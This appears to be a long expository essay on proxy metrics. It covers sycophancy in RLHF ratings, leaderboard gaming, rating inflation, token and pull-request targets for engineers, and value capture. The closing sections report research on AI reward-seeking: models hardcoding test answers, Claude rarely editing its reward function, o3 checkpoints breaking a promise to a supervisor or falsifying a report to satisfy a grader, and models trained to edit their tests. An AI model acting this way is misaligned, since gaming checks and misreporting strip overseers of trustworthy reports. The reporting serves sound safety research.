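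Much of this preference was reasonable, because the gap was often largest where the user was right. But when users made false claims about morals or relationships, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the claim that raters generally reward flattery. They also found causes outside human ratings, such as putting a profile of the user directly before the question, which raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models.

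Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, go further. They tested three families of open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. A base model has learned only to predict text. Instruction tuning then teaches it to imitate example answers, and preference training comes later. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Three of the four were for OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters:

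| What the test measures (OLMo 3) | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer under pressure | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Flatters or avoids criticism when giving advice | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the rise in flattering advice came with instruction tuning. The biggest late rise in agreement with opinions came after preference training, during a stage that rewards answers a program can check.

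The base model's high score in the first row seems to conflict with *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), which found that base models largely keep their answer when a user simply objects, while every later version gives it up more often. But it also found that every base model moves towards an answer that somebody suggests in the question, and moves further if the suggestion comes from a professor. The objections in the test Yang and colleagues used escalated to arguments with citations, so the test may partly measure this tendency to defer to claims, which base models already have.

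Ratings may also have reached these models indirectly. OpenAI says its example answers for instruction tuning come from people or existing models, and an existing model may already have learned to please raters. Yang and colleagues cannot tell whether the sycophancy came by this route or from ordinary text that happens to be sycophantic. But their results make it unlikely that cleaner ratings alone would remove the problem.

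### Length and the leaderboard

Raters also reward length. Wen and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Singhal and others in which a model trained on upvotes from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, produced longer but worse answers. Wang and colleagues point out that surface features like length are easier for a model to produce than better reasoning, so training tends to increase them first.

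Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, publicly ranks AI models by people's votes. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, and the site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. In 2024 it added an adjustment called style control, which estimates how much length and formatting influence the votes and removes that effect from the scores. The adjustment can also remove credit for real quality when a longer answer is better because it is more complete.

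In April 2025 Meta announced that a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on LMArena. Meta had tuned this experimental version for conversation. The version that the public could download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

Later that month Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which argued that the ranking favoured a few large companies. They counted 27 versions that Meta had tested privately on the site before releasing Llama 4. A developer who tests many versions and publishes only the best result benefits from luck as well as quality. With 27 equally good versions and a random error of 10 points in each score, the best score would be about 20 points too high.

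Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 openly available models together had received under 30 per cent. In one of their experiments, training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on Arena-style questions. LMArena disputed the criticism, arguing that any developer could submit more models, so a company that submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly. That answers the complaint about access, but developers can still gain an advantage by choosing the best of many noisy scores.

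### Ratings that drift to the top

A customer who gives a freelancer two stars may keep that person from getting the next job, a harm that voting against a chatbot doesn't cause. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied how this affects ratings on a large website where employers hire people for remote work. The share of contracts with a five-star rating rose from 33 to 85 per cent over the years they studied. Scores also rose in four other marketplaces, including one for home rentals.

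Part of the rise could reflect better work. To separate better work from lower standards, Filippas and colleagues trained a program to predict star ratings from employers' early written comments, then applied it to later ones. The average rating rose from 3.96 stars in 2006 to 4.86 in 2016, but the rating predicted from the comments rose only to 4.25. On that basis, lower standards explain about 68 per cent of the increase. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

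The estimate depends on the method. *Reputation in the Long-Run*, an earlier version by Filippas, Horton and Golden (2017), put the share at 35 to 45 per cent or more. All the figures are lower limits if employers' words also became more generous.

The website also asked employers for a private rating, which it promised not to show to workers or other employers. About 15 per cent of employers said in private that they would probably or definitely not hire the worker again, while fewer than 4 per cent gave three stars or less in public. Of those who would definitely not rehire, 28.4 per cent gave more than four stars in public. For the same contracts and months, private ratings fell while public ratings rose slightly.

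In March 2015 the website began to show each worker's average private rating on their profile. It updated the average only after every five new ratings, so that workers could not tell who had given which score. Private ratings began to rise at once, although the tone of the written comments hardly changed. Employers had little reason to fear revenge from workers who could not identify them, so Filippas and colleagues think that many gave higher scores because they did not want to harm a worker's prospects. Workers may also have told employers that the private score now mattered.

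Their model has only two grades, good and bad. Suppose half the workers succeed at 80 per cent of jobs and the other half at 20 per cent. If every employer rates honestly, a worker whose last rating was good has a 68 per cent chance of succeeding at the next job, and one whose last rating was bad has a 32 per cent chance. If half of the disappointed employers give a good rating anyway, the chance after a good rating drops to 56 per cent, while the chance after a bad one stays at 32. A good rating therefore becomes less informative, but a bad one remains strong evidence against the worker because only disappointed employers give it.

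### Five stars or two thumbs

When most ratings are perfect, small differences determine who gets work and how much they earn. The Erb Institute's *How One Simple Design Change Helped Eliminate Racial Bias in Customer Ratings* describes a 2025 study in *Nature* of nearly 70,000 customer ratings on a home-services platform that replaced five stars with a thumbs up or down. According to Rice Business, the school of one of the co-authors, a difference of a tenth of a point or less could put a worker into a lower income bracket for identical work. Non-white workers earned about 91 cents for every dollar that white workers earned under the star system, and the gap disappeared after the change.

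A small bias can produce a gap like this. If 85 of a white worker's 100 customers give five stars and the rest give four, the average is 4.85. If bias leads ten more of an equally good non-white worker's 100 customers to give four stars instead of five, that worker's average is 4.75. All 200 customers are satisfied and would probably choose thumbs up on the new scale.

Customers can no longer give a slightly lower score on the new scale, but a hostile customer can still choose thumbs down. Comparing white and non-white workers before and after the change accounts for anything that affected all workers equally, but not for anything else that helped non-white workers at the same time. The result also comes from only one platform.

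A thumbs up or down also gives less detail than a five-star scale. According to Murray in Rice Business, the researchers replied that 85 per cent of customers already gave five stars, so little detail was left to lose. Even rare bad ratings can help distinguish careful sellers from careless ones after enough transactions. If careful sellers get a complaint on 1 per cent of sales and careless ones on 10 per cent, a careful seller has a 78 per cent chance of completing 25 sales without a complaint, and a careless one 7 per cent. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a fuller model to eBay data and found that 25 transactions are enough to identify a seller's type correctly more than 95 per cent of the time. That figure comes from their model of how buyers rate and would be too optimistic for a site where buyers are more reluctant to complain.

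### Paying the people who rate AI

Many of the people who rate AI answers do it for a living, so their employers have to measure them as well. Checking whether a rater chose the better answer would take another, more careful rater. Employers therefore often measure whether a rater agrees with other people and how long each task takes.

For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI selected raters partly by how closely their rankings of answers matched those of its own researchers. The raters it chose agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Agreement helps identify raters who click at random, but a bonus for agreement can reward raters for ignoring errors. If only 30 raters in 100 notice an error in a confident answer, a rater who notices it will agree with a random colleague 30 per cent of the time by reporting it and 70 per cent of the time by ignoring it.

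Pay per task has a similar effect on checking. At $1 a comparison, a rater who spends three minutes on each earns $20 an hour. A rater who spends six more minutes on each to look up the facts earns $6.67 an hour. This is the multitask problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described, with checking as the unmeasured work. Raters on hourly pay can face the same pressure through time limits. In September 2025 the *Guardian* reported that people rating Google's AI through a contractor, for about $16 an hour and up, had their time for some tasks cut from 30 minutes to 15.

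Payment rules can distort raters' answers even in a careful experiment. Wen and colleagues knew the right answers, so they could pay for accuracy. For programs, they paid $9 for a correct judgement made with full confidence, $1 for a wrong one, and $2 for "unsure". A rater with no idea whether a program worked would therefore earn $5 on average by claiming certainty, compared with $2 for answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues meant to discourage "unsure", and they warn against reading the confidence scores as true probabilities. The payments were the same before and after the model's training, so they don't explain why raters made more errors afterwards.

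*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stress or distressing material may also change a rater's choices for long periods, and that people who work under the same conditions may change in the same direction. For example, rested raters might choose a careful answer over a comforting one 60 per cent of the time, and strained raters only 40 per cent. If strained raters supply 70 per cent of the choices, the reward model learns that 46 per cent of people prefer the careful answer. Hiring more raters under the same conditions doesn't change that. Checking agreement between raters wouldn't reveal the shift, because two rested raters agree with each other 52 per cent of the time, and so do two strained raters.

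Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, but have no measurements yet. They note that most public evidence about strain comes from people who label harmful content, and much less from people who compare answers. Experiments that vary raters' pay or time limits and measure the effect on a trained model would give stronger evidence, but AI companies hold most of the necessary records.

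The best indirect evidence that labels depend on the rater's situation comes from the three collections that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared. Shapira and colleagues had predicted that people who judge answers to their own questions, as Arena voters do, would be more biased towards agreement because they may share the mistake in the question. Arena's 23.4-point gap on false moral and personal claims fits this prediction. In the older collection, where paid workers chose as if they had written the requests, the gap was 3.4 points. The collections also differ in their questions and the models that answered them, so the rater's role explains an unknown part of the difference.

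## Pull requests and tokens as measures of engineers' work

Software companies can measure their engineers' work without asking anyone for a rating, because engineers' tools record every change. A commit is a bundle of changes to a program's code, saved with a short description. A pull request is a request for colleagues to review one or more commits and merge them into the main version. During 2025 and 2026, as AI tools came to write much of the code, some employers set targets for pull requests, and others began to count the tokens that an engineer's AI tools process.

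Lines of code were an earlier measure of engineers' work. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) note that companies adopted it because it was cheap, and that critics have long objected that it encourages padding and penalises languages that need fewer lines. An engineer who replaces 500 lines with 50 that do the same job has probably improved the program but adds little to the count. Companies kept using the measure because a program's size is closely enough related to the effort behind it to help estimate costs.

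A merged pull request seems a closer measure of contribution, since it is finished work that has passed a check. But *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating any count of activity as a measure of results. In the first two months of compulsory remote work at Microsoft in 2020, pull requests per developer rose by more than 20 per cent, while 78 per cent of developers reported feeling burned out.

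### A mandate to double pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month and did not limit spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

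The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues could not just compare users with non-users, because the early users were already far more productive. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and adjusted for the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. If a new user's count rises by 30 per cent while colleagues' counts rise by 10 per cent, the method credits AI with an increase of about 18 per cent (1.30/1.10 ≈ 1.18).

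Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer first used AI and kept rising with use. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI had raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. The direction of the effect is clearer than its size, as different methods put the average effect of adoption between 14 and 42 per cent. The two lowest estimates were not statistically significant at the usual level.

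The evidence suggests that engineers did not double the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. New features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Pressure from the target would have affected everybody at once, but the count rose by only about 10 per cent around the date of the announcement. He and colleagues note that none of these checks measures how much the added code was worth.

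The count missed a large change in how colleagues checked the work. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company met the demand mostly with AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person reviewing it | 39% | 21% |
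| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If these shares hold for the average developer, pull requests with any human review would have risen from about 19 to 30 a month, and those with a written comment only from about 8 to 9. The count of merged pull requests was accurate throughout, but a merged pull request no longer represented the same thing, so the earlier and later figures were not fully comparable. Review was the unmeasured task at this company, like the technician's advice to customers.

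He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier one fell slightly, and engineers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures cover only short periods and would miss code that is hard to maintain or faults nobody has noticed yet.

The pull request count also left out the cost of AI tools. Monthly spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold over the same months, so the tool's cost per pull request rose about twelvefold.

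The company was an unusually favourable place for AI, with unlimited budgets and many new projects. Adoption raised output by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones. He and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

### From commits to released software

Pull requests are still an intermediate product. A release packages the finished code under a version number so that people can use it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured each stage up to release for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. They matched developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents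 that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

An employer who counted commits would see a rise of 180 per cent, and one who counted releases would see 30 per cent.

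Even the 180 per cent figure can overstate the rise in total commits, because it averages each developer's percentage change. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average rise is 55 per cent, but total commits rise by only 11 per cent. The percentage gains were in fact largest among the least active developers. Agents that work alongside a developer raised commits by 217 per cent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 per cent among the most active quarter.

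Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to work that people still do at the later stages, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate how easily AI output can replace that work with an elasticity of substitution, which is zero when one input cannot replace the other at all. Their estimate is 0.25. If AI output *A* and human effort *H* count equally at some stage, the stage's output is:

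$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If *A* and human effort both start at 1, doubling *A* raises output by 21 per cent. Even an unlimited amount of *A* raises output by only 26 per cent from the starting level, because human effort has not changed.

The number of releases is also a proxy, since people may not use what developers release. Of four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, three had a rise in the number of new apps and one showed little change. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps were poor or whether users had yet to find them. Their data leave out software that companies build for internal use, and their results for agents end in December 2025, so they do not cover models released in 2026.

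### Token leaderboards and spending targets

A token is about four characters of English text. AI providers charge for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, and a coding agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step. An employer's bill shows how many tokens each engineer's agents used, but usually not what the engineer was trying to do.

By early 2026 some technology companies treated a high token count as a sign of a good engineer, and the press called the race for high counts "tokenmaxxing". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes a leaderboard that one employee built at Meta, called Claudeonomics after Anthropic's model Claude. It ranked the top 250 token users among more than 85,000 staff and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". In 30 days its users consumed more than 60 trillion tokens. The top user's 281 billion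 would have cost over $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. The Information reported on the leaderboard on 6 April, and the employee took it down two days later because people outside the company had seen its data.

OpenAI also had a leaderboard, and Agarwal and colleagues cite a report that Salesforce set minimum monthly targets for token spending. In March, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens.

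Executives justified this by claiming large gains in output. Huang expected tokens to make engineers ten times as effective. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. One outstanding engineer is weak evidence for a general rule, since that engineer might do well with far fewer tokens.

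A long-serving Meta engineer quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* suspected that the real aim of the leaderboard was to get people to use AI more. If so, tokens were a reasonable proxy because they measure use, but an expensive one because even use that achieved nothing raised the count.

Amazon wanted at least 80 per cent of its developers to use AI every week, and had an internal leaderboard called Kirorank. On 12 May the *Financial Times* reported that some employees were running an in-house AI tool on trivial tasks to climb the ranking, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon said that usage would not count in performance reviews, but Tom's Hardware reports that several employees believed managers were watching the figures. Amazon closed the leaderboard on 29 May. The Miami Herald reports that its replacement measures AI-assisted code that ships.

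These anecdotes show that some people padded their token use, but nobody has published an estimate of how many did or how many tokens they wasted.

High bills gave companies another reason to change course, and the retreat went on through the rest of the year:

- In May, Uber said that it had used up its AI budget for 2026 by the end of April. Its chief operating officer found the spending "harder to justify" without a proven link to better features, according to Mint's *Amazon warns engineers against ‘tokenmaxxing’*.
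- On 9 June, Meta told staff that it would limit their token use, only weeks after urging them to adopt AI tools, as The Information (2026) reported.
- In September, Meta told engineers that it would not use token counts to evaluate their impact.
- Microsoft, one of the last large companies to act, also limited what its engineers could spend, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*.

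On 27 October Amazon published guidelines for its software engineers that called token counts and lines of code "deeply flawed" measures of productivity. According to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the guidelines also state that measures of AI adoption correlate well with the outputs that matter, and allow managers to use these measures with care. The two positions are compatible, because heavy users may well produce more on average, but a target for tokens would still reward extra use that produces nothing. Amazon advises managers to check whether the output of a team's heaviest users is rising along with their use.

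### What token counts measured at JetBrains

Agarwal and colleagues tested how closely token use corresponds to output at JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers. JetBrains had set no target for token use, so its engineers had less reason to inflate it. The researchers linked the tokens that 404 engineers used in coding agents to their commits over five weeks, from 29 June to 2 August 2026.

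When every engineer's weeks were sorted into five equal groups by number of commits, the week at the 90th percentile of token use had 39 to 240 times as many tokens as the week at the 10th percentile, depending on the group. Two engineers with similar commit counts could therefore be far apart on a token leaderboard.

Some of that gap comes from lasting differences between engineers, such as their role or how they like to work. To remove these, Agarwal and colleagues compared different weeks of the same engineer's work. In weeks when engineers used twice their usual number of tokens, they made about 10 per cent more commits. At that rate, using ten times as many tokens would go with about 35 per cent more commits.

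These figures are associations, because the engineers chose how much to use the agents. A busy week may lead to more token use rather than the reverse, so the 10 per cent is not an estimate of what would happen if an employer ordered everyone to double their spending. Even if the tokens caused all of it, the return would be small.

Random error in the commit count might make the link between commits and tokens look weaker than it is. Token use was about 20 per cent higher in weeks with twice the usual number of commits. When Agarwal and colleagues used lines changed to correct for the error, the increase in tokens was about 40 per cent, still far less than the 100 per cent increase in commits.

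Many of the tokens went on work that a commit count would miss. The best estimate is that up to two-fifths of token use did not vary with the week's commits. In a separate survey, technical staff reported using a coding agent for work other than writing code in 89 per cent of their evaluations, most often data analysis, brainstorming and research. But when asked how they had lost time, they described wrong or poor output in about half of their answers. The token count includes both useful research and wasted attempts.

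Some vendors of analytics software divide token cost by the number of merged pull requests and present the result as the return on AI spending. Judging by the JetBrains data, this ratio can mislead. A week with twice the commits and 1.2 times the tokens has 40 per cent fewer tokens per commit, so an engineer looks more efficient just for having had a busy week. In weeks on a newly released model, engineers used about 45 per cent more tokens for the same number of commits, so the ratio can also get worse when a company changes models.

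The results come from one company, and some of the token use may come from its engineers testing their own AI products. Tokens were a poor guide to commits in the study, but commits leave out design and code review, so the study doesn't measure how well tokens track the total value of an engineer's work.

### Rewarding verified results

One alternative is to reward finished work that passes an independent check, relative to its cost. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, simulated this with language models in place of people. One model played an employee who supervised a second model doing the work. The "token-max" employee had instructions to keep asking for more, and the "outcome-max" employee had instructions to get a correct result cheaply. Neither could see the tests that later checked the work. These were the results for repairs to real software:

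| Tasks | Token-max success | Outcome-max success |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.2% | 66.7% |
| Medium | 43.9% | 48.9% |
| Hard | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| All | 48.8% | 48.2% |

The outcome-max employee used an average of 9,400 tokens per task, compared with 21,100, and had almost the same overall success rate. But on hard tasks its success rate was about 15 percentage points lower.

Xu and colleagues describe two pairs of attempts that illustrate the trade-off. In one pair, the first repair worked under both employees, but the token-max employee then requested extra tests and documentation, using 33,602 tokens instead of 7,696. In the other, both first repairs were faulty. The token-max employee exposed the fault by asking whether older code would still run, while the outcome-max employee approved the repair.

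Dividing results by cost also discourages engineers from taking on hard tasks, because extra spending raises the ratio only if it produces successes at a better rate than the average so far. Suppose an engineer has made 50 repairs for $100 and could make 10 harder ones for another $50. The harder repairs would lower the ratio from 0.5 repairs per dollar to 0.4, so an engineer judged on it would skip them, even if each one was worth $100 to the company. Subtracting the cost from the value of the repairs would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to estimate that value.

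The simulation compares two styles of supervision spelled out in its instructions, so it does not show how real employees would respond to either reward. When Xu and colleagues stated only the goal, without rules about when to continue or stop, average success was the same under both goals and the token savings were small and uncertain.

They also designed a pay scheme to stop employees from approving faulty work. Employees would get a share of the value of verified results and pay a fine if an audit found that they had approved a defect. The fine equals the damage divided by the chance of an audit, so if a defect costs the company $200 and audits catch one in four, the fine is $800.

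Xu and colleagues applied the scheme to repairs from the simulation, assuming employees could inspect the work, but not perfectly. The scheme cut faulty deliveries from 61.3 to 2.9 a week. Correct deliveries also fell, from 38.3 to 19.4, because employees held back work they were unsure about.

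## When the score becomes the goal

Some of the Amazon employees who ran an AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a token leaderboard probably cared about their standing with managers, not tokens. They would have stopped if Amazon had announced that the ranking no longer mattered. An employee who kept running pointless tasks after that to hold the top place would have come to care about the rank itself.

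A person can also mistake the score for the target. A hospital manager might believe that good care consists of short waiting lists. She isn't after a bonus, and she would change course if somebody convinced her that patients were worse off. All of these people behave alike while the score is rewarded and tracks the target, so their different motives show only when it stops tracking the target.

### Value capture

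The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how people come to care about scores in *Value Capture* (2024). Someone starts with rich and subtle values and enters a setting that offers a simplified, usually numerical, version of them. The simple version then takes over their reasoning. Nguyen's examples include step counts on fitness trackers, likes on social media, citation rates and grades. The argument runs roughly as follows:

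1. People's values are complex, and each person has to work out what they amount to in the light of experience.
2. Institutions need scores that they can compare and add up across many settings, so the scores are simple and the same for everyone.
3. Simple scores have an advantage in private thought and public argument, because they are clear and easy to defend.
4. People who live among such scores therefore tend to adopt them in place of their own values.
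5. Someone who does so stops adjusting their values to their own experience, and lets an institution with different interests do part of their thinking.

One of Nguyen's main examples is the ranking of American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before the rankings, applicants had to ask themselves what they wanted from a legal education, but afterwards many aimed for the highest-ranked school that would admit them. This change supports the third and fourth steps, but it doesn't show that applicants came to value rank for its own sake. Employers read the rankings too, so a student who cares only about getting a job has reason to follow them.

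Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) examines why scores are often enjoyable in games but deadening in institutions. Board-game players take on an arbitrary goal because they enjoy the struggle, and they drop it when the game ends. A citation count applies to every researcher in a field, and those who want to keep their jobs can't easily ignore it. Simplicity alone therefore doesn't make a score deadening, since the points in a board game are simpler than any citation count.

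The fifth step is the easiest to dispute. A person who has never exercised may do well to adopt a step count without much thought, and may understand their own health better after a year of walking. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, agrees with Nguyen that something goes wrong in value capture but thinks distortion alone doesn't explain the problem. Every proxy leaves something out but can still help people decide when their true values are too complicated to measure. Neth therefore asks when maximising a proxy makes things worse, which he calls proxy failure.

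Neth finds the main condition in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about optimising an incomplete proxy both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it guarantees a loss only if something the proxy omits can fall far enough, which may not be possible in a given case. It is too strong because it excludes any scale of value with a lowest point, although a proxy can clearly do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

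He proposes another condition, Actual Balance. It requires that at least one thing the proxy ignores is currently above its minimum, and that every possible state in which that thing is at its minimum is worse than the present. When all the things people value compete for the same resources, maximising the proxy eventually drives everything it ignores to the minimum, so under Actual Balance the end state is worse than the start.

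In Neth's example, value is the sum of happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*. Resources limit them to combinations where 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> is at most 20, and the proxy counts only happiness. Maximising the proxy always ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero. This lowers the total from 6 to 4.25 for someone who began with 3 of each, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 for someone who began with 2 of each, so the second person does better by following the proxy than by doing nothing. Both end about 2.4 below the best possible total of 6.64.

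In Neth's model, the harm of a score depends on how good things were before and how far people push it, and Neth accepts that a proxy may be fine if nobody optimises too hard. Nguyen also objects to cases that turn out well, because the person has still given up deciding what to value. Neth's model also keeps true values fixed, which suits a walker who still cares about health while chasing a step count. A walker who now cares only about steps has lost nothing by their own new standard, so the change counts as a loss only if judged by the old values. Nguyen's account of self-government gives a reason to judge it that way, so the two diagnoses complement each other.

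### Managers who confuse the measure with the strategy

The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler tested a related confusion in the laboratory, which they called surrogation, where managers lose sight of a strategy and act as if the measure of it were the strategy. Participants played managers making decisions for a company that had a stated strategy and measures meant to represent it.

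*Lost in Translation* (2012) varied how the managers were paid. Participants surrogated more when their pay depended on a single measure of the strategy than on several. If a company wants loyal customers and pays for survey scores, repeat purchases and referrals together, it is harder to mistake any one of them for loyalty. A 2013 paper by the same researchers varied who chose the strategy. Managers who helped choose it surrogated less, but taking part in discussions without a say in the choice did not have this effect.

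Surrogation differs from the distortion in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where the builder knows that careful work matters but neglects it because only speed is paid for. A manager who surrogates no longer distinguishes the measure from its target, so removing the bonus may not restore the neglected work. But the experiments were short, and the participants had no long attachment to the strategy. The results show how easily people confuse a measure with its target, which is a much smaller effect than the lasting change in values that Nguyen describes.

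### Whether a model pursues its reward

An AI model in training receives no pay it could spend, and it may never observe its reward signal. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued on this basis that a trained model need not have reward as its goal.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. An agent trained to eat pizza would count as one if it chose the reward signal over the pizza. Training strengthens whatever computation came before the reward, and that computation may have nothing to do with reward. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right, where the coin usually was. It still ran to the right when developers moved the coin, so it had learned to pursue neither the coin nor the reward.

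The essay covers training methods that adjust a policy directly, including the standard ones for language models. It doesn't cover agents that predict the reward of each possible plan and pick the plan with the highest, because their search is aimed at reward. *When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target?*, a forum question about the essay, cites the writer Gwern's opposing view that reward is the goal for a broad range of algorithms.

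In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner discusses coding models that write the expected answers into their programs. Such a model has found an unintended way to pass the tests, but Turner does not count this as pursuing the reward signal. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment that led Claude by stages towards altering its own reward function, which Claude did in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

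But Turner has withdrawn one of his arguments. He had reasoned that a goal must form early in training to become the main one, and that an untrained system knows nothing about reward. A language model has already read much about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so it can think about reward and training can strengthen those thoughts. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously. One reader of Turner's follow-up suggested a middle position, in which models like OpenAI's o3 act as if they want to "solve the task", where the task means whatever the tests check. Such a model could cheat on every test it met without tampering with the reward function.

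### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A model that aims to do what its developer wants behaves the same as one that aims for a high score from its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers, whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research, distinguished between the two by changing what the model believed. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This definition is broader than Turner's concept of a reward optimiser because it doesn't require the model to prefer reward to everything else.

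Stating the grader's preferences in a prompt would not have worked well, since a capable model may recognise a test. In one case GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a trap and sided with the user. Højmark and colleagues instead trained the models further on invented memos, style guides, news articles and other documents that described the grader's preferences as fact. The documents never showed a model acting on those preferences, so the models could not simply copy the behaviour.

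Their first attempts described only one party's wishes, and failed. A model told that the grader liked a certain style tended to infer that users liked it too. They therefore made two copies of each model. One learned that the grader preferred, say, single quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy trained on roughly 9,200 documents. If *p* is the share of the first copy's answers that use single quotation marks, and *q* is the share of the second copy's, the measure of reward-seeking is:

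$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Using log odds keeps the measure comparable when a feature is already very common or very rare. A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than the rival.

They first tested the method on versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in most cases. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

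Then they applied it to four checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training. The checkpoints came from an o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so they are not the model OpenAI released. For each checkpoint, the researchers made 36 copies, one for each combination of three features of coding style, six pairings of four parties and two directions of belief. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence relative to every other party grew from the early to the late checkpoint. Pairings without the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on some other sets, including one of realistic programming exercises.

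Højmark and colleagues also tried a choice with more at stake. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool and then found that it could not finish the task without it. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Taught that the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Taught the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
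| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the model's odds of breaking a promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. In one run, the late-checkpoint model recalled that leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, noted that the grader's tests would fail if it gave up, and broke the promise. The pattern was similar in a second task, which involved falsifying a report.

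Training models to cheat on tests had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another safety group, supplied versions of two open models that had learned to edit the tests they had to pass. After that training, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

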